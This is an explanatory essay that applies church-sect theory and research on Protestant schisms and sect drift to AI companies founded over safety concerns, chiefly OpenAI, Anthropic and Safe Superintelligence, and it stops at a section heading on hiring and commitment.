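# Sect-to-church drift as a model for AI labs founded over safety

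## Sects, churches and the AI labs founded over safety

Church-sect theory is a set of ideas in the sociology of religion about how religious groups relate to the society around them. A sect is a group that broke away from a larger body to restore an older faith or standard and is at odds with the surrounding society, while a church is at peace with it. Sociologists have long observed that sects which survive and grow tend to become more like churches, and that this change often prompts another group to break away.

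Some AI companies seem to parallel religious sects, because their founders broke away over fears that others would build advanced AI carelessly. OpenAI was founded in 2015 in response to Google. A group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and one of OpenAI's founders started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Sociologists have proposed causes for the drift from sect to church, so one can ask whether companies that broke away over safety also come to resemble the ones they left, and whether the same causes act on them.

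### From two types to one scale

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished churches from sects solely by how people become members, since people are born into a church but choose to join a sect. William Swatos explains in *Church-Sect Theory*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, that Weber meant the two as ideal types, which are simplified constructs for comparing real organisations. Weber did not offer them as standards that real groups ought to meet.

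Ernst Troeltsch, a theologian and an associate of Weber's, changed the criterion. In the history of Christianity he saw a majority that compromised with secular life (family, trade, politics, learning), represented by the church, and a minority that refused to, represented by the sect. This made the distinction richer but harder to apply. Anyone can find out whether people join a group by birth or by decision, but observers disagree about what counts as a compromise. The same problem arises with AI companies, where one reader may see a revised safety policy as surrender and another may see it as good sense.

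In *The Social Sources of Denominationalism* (1929), the American theologian H. Richard Niebuhr treated church and sect as two ends of a continuum and described how groups move along it. The children of a sect's founders never chose the faith as their parents did. Austere habits also make members prosperous, and prosperous people object less to the society around them. Niebuhr concluded that a sect in the strict sense cannot outlast its founding generation. The encyclopedia article *Sects and Cults* gives two corrections to this claim. Liston Pope's 1942 research suggested that much of the accommodation often happens while the founders are still alive, which matters for companies as young as these AI labs. J. Milton Yinger and Bryan Wilson showed that some sects, such as the Amish and the Jehovah's Witnesses, never become churches.

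By then the scheme was becoming unwieldy. Howard Becker had expanded the two types to four and Yinger had made them six, and authors defined each type by several features without agreeing on which. In 1963 the sociologist Benton Johnson replaced these features with one, defining a church as a group that accepts its social environment and a sect as one that rejects it. Johnson's article *Church and Sect Revisited* (1971) still found little agreement on the definition, though most sociologists accepted that it should include a group's attitude to its environment.

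Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge then turned Johnson's either-or distinction into a matter of degree, which they called tension. A group's tension is how far it differs from its environment, is at odds with it and keeps apart from it. *Sectarian Groups and Social Issues* (Lawson, 2001) traces the idea and applies it to several American religions, whose histories include a good example of each of these three features.

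- **Difference.** Seventh-day Adventists kept Saturday as the Sabbath when nearly everyone in the United States worked a six-day week. They also gave up meat, coffee, tea and alcohol.
- **Antagonism.** Jehovah's Witnesses refused to salute the flag. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that schools could compel children to do so, a wave of violence against Witnesses followed. The hostility ran both ways, since their president had bitterly attacked other religions, commerce and governments.
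- **Separation.** After the killing of their prophet in 1844, Mormons fled to Utah, where for several decades they lived beyond the political control of the federal government.

In *Sectarian Tension*, Bainbridge and Stark (1980) used existing data on American Christian denominations to examine whether tension can be measured. They found that a variety of measures ranked the denominations consistently, in an order that matched intuitions about which were more sectlike. This shows that researchers can place groups on the scale, but it doesn't explain why a group moves along it. Swatos raises a further difficulty with using a single variable, because societies differ too, and a sect that faces a religious monopoly is in a different position from one among many competitors.

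### Three foundings and their grievances

In *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements* (2001), Pitchford, Bader and Stark suggest that researchers studying a religious split record the issues, the leading figures on each side and the ties among those who left. They also suggest asking whether the leavers found the parent body too lax or too strict, or whether their leaders mainly wanted to lead. These questions are worth asking of the AI companies too.

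Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI developer, the year before, and the founders feared that one company might control the most powerful systems. They promised research free of any need to produce a financial return. Musk also says he fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who dismissed the danger and called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over machines. OpenAI fits the pattern of a sect only loosely, because it was founded in opposition to Google but did not break away from a parent organisation. Sutskever came from Google, but the founders as a group had not left a single laboratory.

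Anthropic is a much clearer case of schism. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and six colleagues announced in December 2020 that they were leaving, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei contributed. The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a longer account in *The Atlantic*, which 龙 summarised in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. In that account, the trouble started in 2017, when OpenAI needed money and Brockman and Sutskever devised a "Countries Plan" under which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning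 AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Amodei objected by email that the plan would worsen an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI's spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

A later dispute looks even more like a religious one. OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safer AGI project if one appeared. While OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei pushed to deny Microsoft a veto over any future acquisition of OpenAI, because an acquisition was the most likely way to keep that promise. Altman said Microsoft would not agree. Amodei reportedly counted this as one of the times Altman misled him. He also objected that OpenAI's commercial turn departed from its original promise about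 financial returns. In both quarrels Amodei was holding the organisation to its own founding texts, as sect leaders typically do. His rank was less typical, since Pitchford and colleagues note that such leaders usually come from the lower or younger clergy, and Amodei ran research.

量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose's article, describes the seven planning in a secret chat group which researchers to take, where to raise money and how many chips they would need. They code-named the exit talks "The Divorce". Anyone starting an AI company has to make such plans, so they do little to show whether the seven left out of ambition. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), the personal and principled grievances are hard to separate. Hao writes that Amodei saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger to humanity,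 where others might have seen an ordinary executive's manoeuvring. For someone who expects a company's chief to control such a powerful technology, distrust of the chief is also a worry about safety.

Safe Superintelligence came out of a later crisis at OpenAI. Sutskever, by then its chief scientist, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Within days Sutskever publicly regretted the decision, and Altman returned. Sutskever left in May 2024 and a month later announced the new company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. It is easy to infer a complaint about OpenAI's product cycles, but Sutskever did not make one, and when he left he said he was confident that his old colleagues would build AGI safely. His personal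 conflict with Altman is better documented. In a memo to fellow directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of a pattern of lying. OpenAI answered with an outside law firm's review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

### What corresponds to what

The comparison needs a counterpart in the companies for each part of the religious account.

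| In religion | In AI | For Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Parent church | Parent lab: the developer the founders left | OpenAI |
| Members | Staff | Researchers at first, many from the AI safety community; now a far more mixed workforce |
| Creed | Safety commitments: published promises to do, or refrain from, something for the sake of safety | The Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the capabilities of its models to the safeguards it must have |
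| Surrounding society | The lab's environment: everything outside it that it must deal with | Rivals, investors, customers, governments and the public |

Some rows fit better than others (employees draw salaries, for example, and most believers do not). The last row needs the most care, because a breakaway lab's quarrel is at first with its parent, but tension concerns the whole environment. Anthropic could stay on bad terms with OpenAI for decades while growing more comfortable with investors and governments. That would still be drift, which means a lasting fall in a group's tension with its environment, whatever the cause.

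### Looking for tension in a company

Difference is the easiest mark to observe. An observer can compare a lab's safety commitments with those of its rivals, then check what it tests before a release, what it publishes, and whether it ever holds a model back. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their commitments since first making them, so the comparison needs dates. It also needs to show whether the lab or its rivals changed. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. If that worked, rivals would adopt Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic would become less different without having given anything up. Something similar happened to the Adventists when the rest of the country changed its habits. Lawson notes that the spread of the five-day week in the 1930s removed most of the difficulty of keeping Saturday free.

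Antagonism is easy to observe in lawsuits, protests, official sanctions and rude remarks, but hard to interpret. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi invited the industry's leaders to join hands on stage. Altman and Amodei only touched elbows, according to 量子位. This is poor evidence of a conflict over beliefs, because the heads of rival firms dislike each other in many industries that have no creed to fight over.

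The reason for the hostility matters too. On the day in November 2026 when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, formerly a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Anthropic's critics in the safety movement accuse it of being too much like other AI companies, whereas the mobs of 1940 attacked Jehovah's Witnesses for being too unlike their neighbours. A tally that combined both kinds of hostility would show rising tension just when stricter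 believers were complaining of drift.

To gauge separation, researchers of religion ask how many of a member's five closest friends belong to the group. Equivalent measures for a lab might be the share of its staff who came from the AI safety community, where people go when they leave, and whose money pays for the work. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from that community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Hao portrays the movement's adherents in Silicon Valley at the time as a closed circle who largely worked, lived and dated among themselves. But the circle included people at several companies and supplied safety staff to both OpenAI and Anthropic. The separation therefore belonged at least partly to the movement, and a newcomer hired from elsewhere in the industry might never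 have shared it. Safe Superintelligence tried to separate itself from customers instead, planning at its founding to sell nothing until it had its one product.

Bainbridge and Stark could compare many denominations, but we would learn very little from ranking three labs. Tracking each mark in the same company over time seems more promising.

### Religious language about the labs

Writers have been describing AI companies in religious terms for some time, usually without drawing on the sociology of religion. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) calls the heads of the leading labs "gods", above an illustration of stone tablets that carry the commandments in binary code. Hao goes further and describes two camps, one fearful of AI and one eager for it, that speak "from the same bible". Both camps treat AGI as more or less certain, and each wants its own adherents to control how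 AGI is developed. These shared beliefs are a weaker objection to calling Anthropic a sect than they may seem, because sects share most of their parent groups' beliefs and fight over what those beliefs require.

The forum post *The AI safety movement is way too sectarian* applies the word "sect" to Anthropic's founding and to later departures from OpenAI. It uses the word as a criticism, arguing that people who insist on purity give up their influence over the companies that matter. It also predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance because it would never have enough computing power. Anthropic has since become one of the leading developers, so at least one breakaway group left and still gained influence. A postscript raises the more cynical possibility that Anthropic's founders used safety to justify a company that would make them rich, but the post offers no evidence for it.

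None of Hao, the forum post and *AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism* (2026), a personal essay, draws on Niebuhr, Johnson or Stark or tries to measure tension. The essay comes closest to an account of how such groups change. It describes OpenAI arising to counter DeepMind and Anthropic arising to counter OpenAI, with each in turn claiming guardianship over the technology. It attributes this pattern to people who think AI is too dangerous to spread widely and conclude that they must stay at the frontier themselves. The labs in the essay therefore seek authority because their founders are afraid, whereas Niebuhr's sects settle down because their members become comfortable. The two accounts are compatible, since Troeltsch's church also set out to govern the world by its own values and made compromises with the world in the attempt.

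## How often churches split and what becomes of the breakaways

Church-sect theory predicts drift only for sects that succeed. Everton (2005), in *Social Mobility and Sect Transformation*, includes that condition in the theory's central claim, so a sect that folds early is not evidence for or against it. If few breakaways last, the theory describes only a minority of them, and we should be slow to apply it to any particular new sect.

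### How many breakaways succeed

New churches are easy to start in the United States. The encyclopedia article *The Development of American Religion* counts 20 denominations (national organisations of local congregations) in 1800 and more than 1,000 in 1988. J. Gordon Melton, who compiles an encyclopedia of American religions, identified more than 750 Protestant groups in North America, according to the article *Religious Movements*. These totals don't show how many of the groups grew.

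Most breakaways probably did not grow much. *The Patterns, Sources, and Implications of Rapid Church Growth within International Seventh-day Adventism* (2019) estimates that hundreds of new religious groups form around the world each year and that only a tiny fraction grow much. Even among those, most eventually stagnate and then decline. High tension is part of the problem, since a group at odds with its neighbours has trouble recruiting them.

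In 1981 Stark and Bainbridge published a study that improved on estimates by listing sects born in the United States and recording what became of each. They reprinted it in 1985 as a chapter of their book *The Future of Religion*. Pitchford and colleagues, including Stark, later pointed out its weaknesses. It covers only American groups, and published accounts of sects leave out so much that Stark and Bainbridge could code only a few crude features of each one. Such coding is more likely to show whether a sect grew than whether its members gradually stopped objecting to their neighbours' habits.

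Success is also hard to define. Pitchford and colleagues consider growth, survival and influence on the wider culture, and find difficulties with each. A group that is alive today may collapse tomorrow, and a small one may satisfy its members for generations. Some groups start out hoping to become very large and later describe themselves as a "saving remnant", a faithful few who were never meant to be many. An outsider who meets such a group late in its life can't easily tell whether its exclusivity was a cause or a result of its growth stopping. It is unclear, too, which groups to count. Pitchford and colleagues note that some of the "groups" in reference books amount to little more than one person and that person's writings. Counting these as failed sects gives a much higher failure rate than leaving them out.

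### Methodism, from sect to church

American Methodism is a well-documented example of a sect that succeeded and became a church. *Religion and Religious Affiliation*, by Finke and Schwadel, puts Methodists at 2.5 percent of the country's church adherents (members and their children) in 1776, before they organised as a denomination in 1784, and at 34.2 percent in 1850. Over the same period, the share belonging to the three leading colonial churches (Congregational, Episcopalian and Presbyterian) fell from 55 percent to 19 percent, although all three kept gaining members.

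Methodists grew so fast partly because their congregations cost little to run. Circuit riders supervised several congregations each for low pay, local volunteers did much of the preaching, and few of either group had attended a seminary. The older churches insisted on trained ministers, who were scarce, expected a salary and were reluctant to move to the frontier. Methodists also held camp meetings, revivals where preachers made emotional appeals for conversion. Their bishop Francis Asbury likened these meetings to "fishing with a large net".

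Later in the nineteenth century the Methodists replaced their itinerant preachers with settled, seminary-trained clergy, and their growth began to resemble that of the churches they had overtaken. Around the turn of the century they were also moving away from revivals and from holiness teaching, the doctrine that a believer can attain a life free of deliberate sin. This shift from sect to church set off new schisms, as Methodists who objected broke away and founded a series of holiness sects. Most of these faded, though a few helped to start denominations that grew in the twentieth century.

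Finke and Schwadel's twentieth-century figures are in adherents per 1,000 Americans, and the earlier figures can be roughly converted to that measure. About 17 percent of Americans were active in a church in 1776 and 34 percent in 1850, so Methodists were about 4 per 1,000 Americans in 1776 and 116 in 1850. The bodies that now form the United Methodist Church had 66 per 1,000 in 1925, 64 in 1950 and 31 in 1999. Part of the fall after 1850 may come from a narrower definition of Methodist, but adding the two African Methodist denominations that Finke and Schwadel list separately would raise the 1925 figure by only about 10. From 1925 to 1999, the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination, rose from 0.4 per 1,000 to 9.

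In *The Churching of America, 1776-2005*, Finke and Stark see this as part of a general process in which successful churches lose their vigour and less worldly groups replace them. The Methodist record fits this, but the arrival of millions of Catholics from Europe would have cut the Methodists' share of adherents whatever their ministers did. Finke and Schwadel accept that immigration explains part of the fall but think it cannot explain such a sudden change. Some slowdown was also likely because the Methodists already had a third of the country's adherents, which left fewer people to convert. The change in clergy and the retreat from holiness teaching are better evidence of drift than the membership figures, because a group can shrink without becoming more worldly.

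The change from sect to church took about a century. Niebuhr assumed that it could go only one way. *The New Holy Clubs* (2001) tests that assumption with data on Methodist congregations that may have moved back toward being sects.

### Which sects are likeliest to change

The British sociologist Bryan Wilson thought it was a mistake to expect every sect to develop in the same way. As Lawson recounts, Wilson sorted sects by their "response to the world", meaning what they think is wrong with it and what they propose to do about it. Conversionist sects try to save people one at a time by converting them. Adventist sects expect God to overturn the present order soon and prepare for it. Introversionist sects withdraw from the world to protect their own holiness, and gnostic sects teach special knowledge that helps members do well in the world.

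Wilson argued that conversionist sects are the most likely to become denominations. They often admit newcomers before those newcomers have absorbed the group's standards, and their preachers have to appeal to outsiders. Methodism fits this description well. Introversionist sects have little reason to please outsiders and may avoid them altogether, so they can stay strict for a long time. They also tend to stay small, and many die out after a few generations.

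Still, growth doesn't always bring accommodation. Sociologists cite the Jehovah's Witnesses as a sect that never became a church, yet Finke and Schwadel put them at 1 per 1,000 Americans in 1955 and 7 in 1999. In Wilson's scheme the Witnesses are an adventist sect, but they also seek converts energetically, so real sects can combine features that his types keep apart.

The founding plans of the AI labs differ in a similar way. Anthropic resembles a conversionist sect because it hopes to change its rivals' behaviour, which requires it to deal with them and to matter to them. Safe Superintelligence was closer to the introversionist type because it planned to sell nothing until it had its one product. If Wilson's reasoning applies to AI labs, Anthropic should come under pressure to accommodate sooner, while Safe Superintelligence should find it easier to keep its original aims but harder to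 influence anyone. This prediction is based on the two labs' founding plans, which could change.

### When churches split

Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, studied what makes a church more likely to split. They compiled the histories of 178 denominations in the Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed families. These were nearly all the denominations in those families that had ever reached 1,000 members; the records of smaller ones were too poor to use. They then treated each year of each denomination's history as a separate observation and checked whether a schism happened that year.

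They found 68 schisms in the hundred years, or about two every three years. Splits were fairly common in American Protestantism as a whole but rare for any one denomination. At the average rate in their simplest model, a denomination would go about 130 years between schisms.

People disagree in every denomination, but the disagreement only sometimes ends in a split. Sutton and Chaves argue that schisms usually follow attempts by national leaders to consolidate power. Leaders may create or merge national organisations, tighten control over existing ones, or try to impose a single policy on a matter that congregations had been free to decide for themselves.

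The Methodist split over slavery is their best example. Northern and southern Methodists had disagreed about slavery since 1784. In 1816 they agreed that slaveholders could not hold church office in states where the law allowed them to free their slaves. The compromise held until 1844, when a southern bishop came to own slaves by inheritance and marriage. Georgia law forbade him to free them, so he had not broken the rule, but the General Conference tried to remove him anyway. The southerners formed their own church in 1846. The two sides had disagreed for some sixty years, but they split only after the national body tried to enforce one side's view.

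Mergers can have the same effect. In 1939 the southern church joined two other denominations to form the Methodist Church, and some of its congregations broke away because they refused to share a denomination with African-American congregations. (A schism need not have an admirable principle behind it.)

To test the argument, Sutton and Chaves estimated how the yearly rate of schism, *r*, changes with *t*, the number of years since the denomination's last major reorganisation. After a founding or a merger, the rate is

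r = exp(−6.180 − 0.451 ln t)

and after a schism it is

r = exp(−7.833 + 0.105 ln t).

These equations give the following numbers of schisms per year among 10,000 bodies that each have 1,000 members and do not belong to a liberal church federation.

| Years since the last event | After a founding or merger | After a schism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |

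The rate of schism one year after a founding or merger is about five times the rate one year after a schism, but the difference disappears by the twentieth year. Sutton and Chaves think that a schism gives some protection against another split because it separates the quarrelling factions and makes leaders wary of further controversy. Both the parent and the breakaway are protected. It would make sense for this to last about a generation, since the people who lived through the quarrel eventually hand over to others who did not.

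The figure of five is imprecise. It is based on only 68 schisms, and the standard error that Sutton and Chaves report allows a ratio from about 1.2 to about 22. The evidence on mergers is also weaker than their conclusion suggests. When they estimated the effect of mergers separately, the rate of schism appeared to fall just after a merger and rise later, the opposite of what they had predicted. This result was far from statistically significant, so they treated mergers and foundings alike. There is therefore good reason to think that newly founded denominations are fragile, but the claim that mergers cause schisms rests more on cases like the one in 1939.

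Larger denominations split more often. Sutton and Chaves estimate a coefficient of 0.435 on the logarithm of membership, so a denomination of 100,000 members splits about 7.4 times (100^0.435) as often as one of 1,000, other things being equal. The risk rises much more slowly than membership, so a hundred separate denominations of 1,000 would together have more than 13 times as many schisms as the single large one.

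Sutton and Chaves cannot say why size matters. Large denominations may contain more kinds of people, or their leaders may find it harder to keep control. The one direct measure of social uniformity, whether a denomination had a distinct ethnic identity, made no significant difference.

Tolerance of disagreement seems to make schisms less likely. Denominations in the liberal National Council of Churches or its predecessor had about 70 percent fewer schisms than others of similar size and history, while membership in a conservative federation had no detectable effect. Sutton and Chaves attribute the liberal churches' lower rate to their acceptance of internal differences rather than to federation membership itself. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out most of the strictest conservative churches, which makes the contrast less reliable.

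Schisms were not measurably more frequent when more Americans belonged to Protestant churches or when fewer businesses were failing, so a richer supply of members and money did not seem to encourage them. Wars, immigration and a recent run of schisms elsewhere had no measurable effect either. Sutton and Chaves had predicted the result for members and money. A church schism mostly rearranges existing congregations, with their members and donations, so the rebels don't need to find new members or donors.

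### From 68 schisms to three labs

By December 2026 OpenAI had existed for about 11 years, Anthropic for between five and six, and Safe Superintelligence for two and a half, for a total of fewer than 20 years of observation, compared with the 8,125 in Sutton and Chaves's models. If labs split at the average rate for churches, we would expect about 0.15 schisms in that time. There has been at least one, when Amodei's group left OpenAI, and arguably another, when Sutskever left.

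The labs on the list were picked because they had been through a schism, so this sample can't show that labs in general split ten times as often as churches. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence are there because their founders left OpenAI, and OpenAI is counted as a parent lab for the same reason. A fair estimate would have to include AI companies of similar age and size that never split. It would also need a firm rule about what counts as a schism. Researchers have recently resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, but a resignation is only a schism if the people who leave start a rival.

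The reasons for church schisms may be more useful here than the rates. Amodei's group had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for several years before it left. The Methodist case suggests looking at what the leaders did shortly before the split, especially whether they settled a question they had left open. The terms of Microsoft's investment are a plausible candidate, since they bore on whether OpenAI could keep its promise to assist a safer rival. One episode cannot show that these terms caused the split, but any later split could be checked for a similar decision.

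The finding about resources should not be applied to AI at all. A breakaway denomination takes congregations with it, and those congregations often own their buildings and can support a minister from the start. The founders of a breakaway lab take their knowledge and perhaps some colleagues, but must find someone to pay for an enormous amount of computing power. The supply of investment therefore very likely affects how many of them try. Sutton and Chaves suggest extending their argument about consolidation to political parties, unions and social movements, which depend heavily on voluntary commitment, but a company with salaried staff only partly fits that description.

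The rates also don't measure how breakaways fare. Sutton and Chaves recorded each schism as an event in the parent denomination's history, and they left out any group that never reached 1,000 members. Their data contain almost no outright failures, since 49 of the 51 disappearances were mergers with another body.

Studying only the sects that survived can make drift look more common than it is. Suppose 100 sects begin equally strict, and 50 later relax while 50 stay strict. If 20 of the relaxed sects survive but only 5 of the strict ones do, 80 percent of the survivors will have drifted, compared with half of all the sects. Following each survivor from its founding would not correct the error, because the strict sects that died would still be missing. If strict groups are better at surviving, as some sociologists believe, studying only survivors would instead make drift look less common than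 it is.

We face the same problem with AI labs. Anthropic is easy to study because it became one of the leading developers. If a handful of researchers left a company over safety, refused to compromise, ran out of money within a year and took jobs elsewhere, they would leave little to study. To find out how often safety-founded labs drift, someone would need to list them as they are founded and follow all of them, including those that close or sell to a larger company.

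## Growth, new members and rising wealth

Niebuhr attributes drift to members who never chose the break and to members who have grown richer. These causes often occur together, but either can act alone. A sect could fill with newcomers as poor as its founders, or the founders could grow rich and less inclined to conflict before anyone new joined.

### Why the children of a poor sect tend to rise

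For decades, sociologists followed Niebuhr in attributing the rising wealth of later members to a sect's austere habits. As Everton recounts, Stark and Bainbridge argued in 1985 that regression to the mean would produce much of this rise whatever the sect taught.

Regression to the mean is the tendency for people with an extreme value of some trait to have children who are closer to the average. If the trait has the same mean and spread in both generations, then

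expected trait of a child = mean + correlation × (parent's trait − mean)

The correlation measures how closely children resemble their parents. At 1, we would expect a child to match the parent, and at 0 we could not predict the child's position from the parent's. Suppose we score occupations from 0 to 100 with an average of 50, a sect recruits people who average 30, and the correlation is 0.4. Their children will average 50 + 0.4 × (30 − 50) = 42. If the same rule holds for the next generation, the grandchildren will average 46.8, without any influence from the sect's teaching in either generation.

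The argument applies only to traits that cluster around an average and vary between generations. Stark and Bainbridge had in mind traits that help people gain wealth or power and are not entirely fixed at birth, such as intelligence. The argument would be much weaker for a sect whose members are poor because of their race, since their children would face the same barrier. It also can't explain why a sect would end up richer than its neighbours, because it predicts that children will move towards the average but not past it.

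Stark and Bainbridge expected members who had risen in society to find the sect's demands too heavy and to press for more respectable beliefs and practices. A more respectable sect attracts better-off recruits, who press for further changes, so the process can sustain itself.

### Fathers and sons in the General Social Survey

Everton tested the first step of this argument, that members of sects rise more than other people. He used data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on 3,229 white men interviewed between 1991 and 2000 who still belonged to the broad religious tradition of their childhood. He sorted their occupations and their fathers' into five levels, with farming at the bottom, followed by two levels of manual work and two of nonmanual work. He used conservative Protestants to represent sects. Of their fathers, 21 percent had been in the top category,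 compared with 37 percent of the fathers of mainline Protestants, who belong to the older and generally more liberal denominations.

In Everton's preferred model, conservative Protestants were 1.99 times as likely as other men to rise one step, 2.36 times as likely to rise two and 7.69 times as likely to rise four, from a farm to the top category. (The figure for three steps is 2.69, but that comparison leaves out Catholics.)

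The raw difference is much smaller. Among farmers' sons, 27.5 percent of conservative Protestants, 26.0 percent of Catholics and 22.6 percent of mainline Protestants reached the top category. The model gives larger figures because it adjusts for the number of fathers and sons each tradition had in each occupation, and for the number of sons who stayed in their fathers' occupations. It therefore gives more weight to a rise into the top category in a tradition with few men in that category.

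Everton's appendix lists the number of men in every combination of father's and son's occupation. By those counts, about 46 percent of conservative Protestants rose at least one step above their fathers, compared with 38 percent of the other men. But more of the conservative Protestants had fathers near the bottom and so had room to rise. Among men whose fathers were below the top category, 57 percent of conservative Protestants rose and 60 percent of the others did. Conservative Protestants rose more often overall because they started lower, as regression to the mean predicts, and Everton makes the same point in answer to a likely objection. There is no sign in the counts that a strict upbringing helped men rise further than others who started at the same level, although other differences between the groups, such as where they lived, could be hiding such an effect.

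Everton did not test whether the men who rose were the ones who softened their beliefs. *Revisiting the Social Sources of American Christianity 1972–1998* (Park and Reimer, 2002) gives some reason to doubt that rising status reliably leads to softer beliefs. It used the same survey over 26 years, with about 38,000 respondents. Evangelicals averaged 11.8 years of education and mainline Protestants 12.9, a gap that would take roughly 90 years to disappear at the rate it was closing. About two-thirds of the evangelicals' gain came from better-educated young people replacing their elders, as a generational account would predict. However, Park and Reimer cite earlier studies in which evangelicals and Mormons gained considerable status and still kept their sectarian character.

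They also describe the link between class and sect membership as weak. Sects attract both rich and poor, and people usually join because a friend or relative already belongs. Many fully accept the teachings only after joining, if they ever do.

### Which clergy doubted the founding doctrine

Stockard, Stanley and Johnson (2001), in *Moving from Sect to Church*, looked at belief directly by surveying clergy in three Holiness denominations. In 1994 they sent questionnaires to 235 ministers in Oregon and received 146 back. All three denominations taught that after conversion, a second experience called sanctification cleanses a believer's sinful nature, a teaching many Methodists had given up.

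Stockard and colleagues scored ministers' attachment to the doctrine of sanctification by combining answers to five questions, including whether the minister believed it, thought it important to emphasise and had preached on it in the past year. Scores ran from 5, the most traditional, to 20, the least. The average was 8, so most ministers still held the doctrine. But 31 percent doubted or rejected the idea that sanctification removes original sin, and nearly a third had preached on sanctification no more than twice that year.

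The table gives the change in score that goes with each characteristic when the others in the model stay the same. A higher score means weaker attachment.

| Characteristic | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Belongs to the Church of God rather than the Church of the Nazarene | +2.5 |
| Belongs to the Evangelical Church rather than the Church of the Nazarene | +1.4 |
| Has a parent who was a minister | +0.7 |
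| Is ten years younger | about +0.4 |
| Serves a church with 100 more people on Sunday | about +0.3 |

Denomination made the largest difference. Church size could matter almost as much when comparing the smallest church, with an attendance of 13, to the largest, with 800. Education made no significant difference once the model included everything else, but nearly all the ministers had finished college, so there was little variation to study. Together with the ministers' other theological views, these characteristics accounted for nearly half of the variation in the score.

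The results for age and parentage fit Niebuhr's account. Clergy who were ministers' children were less attached to the doctrine than their colleagues, despite having heard it all their lives. This effect was only just statistically significant, and having a minister for a parent is a rough measure of generation, because many of the other clergy may also have grown up in the church as children of lay members.

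A single survey can't show whether the younger ministers will stay doubtful, since some may grow more traditional with age. It also can't show why ministers of large churches were less attached to the doctrine. A large and varied congregation may press its minister to conform, or a minister who wants a large congregation may play down whatever makes the church unusual. Stockard and colleagues say they have no direct evidence linking differences between ministers to change in a whole denomination.

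The Evangelical Church shows that the newest sect is not always the strictest. It formed in 1968 from congregations that refused to join a merger with the Methodists, and many of its ministers would have been present at the founding. Stockard and colleagues therefore expected them to hold most firmly to sanctification, but the Nazarenes were more traditional. The researchers found that the Evangelical Church's founders had cared more about defending other evangelical doctrines, so its ministers may have stayed loyal to the original reasons for the break.

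### Seven founders and 5,000 staff

Anthropic has changed its membership far faster than a church can. It had seven founders in 2021 and now has more than 5,000 employees, according to Nolan. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee has been there for about nine months. If he is right, about half the staff arrived after February 2026. A church that relied on births would need decades to reach the same point.

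New employees at Anthropic are more like converts to a growing church, some of whom come for the doctrine and some for other reasons, than like the children of a sect, because they applied for their jobs. They had no part in the decision to break with OpenAI, and most of them joined a successful company rather than a risky new one.

People probably joined for mixed reasons from early on. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that in late 2022 he was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI, but chose Anthropic after one of its co-founders told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. This is one junior employee's memory, but it matches Park and Reimer's point that people join a group through someone they have met.

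Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision. On the day its shares began trading, its president, Daniela Amodei, said Anthropic was unlike other technology companies largely because of its "safety-first" culture. Five sources can identify a problem but can't show how widespread it is, and we should expect a company's president to praise its culture on such a day.

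The company does try to pass on its beliefs. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article saying that Dario Amodei leads the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". If people often come to believe after they join, this could bring newcomers closer to the founders' views. The ministers' children in Oregon are a reason for some caution, since they had presumably heard more sermons than most people.

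The kind of person Anthropic hires is changing too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts made up a shrinking share of its technical hiring, and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment than before. By August 2026, the AI agents that employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. If each employee gets more done this way, the company may be able to grow with fewer hires, which would slow the turnover in its membership. People who work with less supervision also have more room to act on their convictions, whatever those are.

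### How much hiring dilutes commitment

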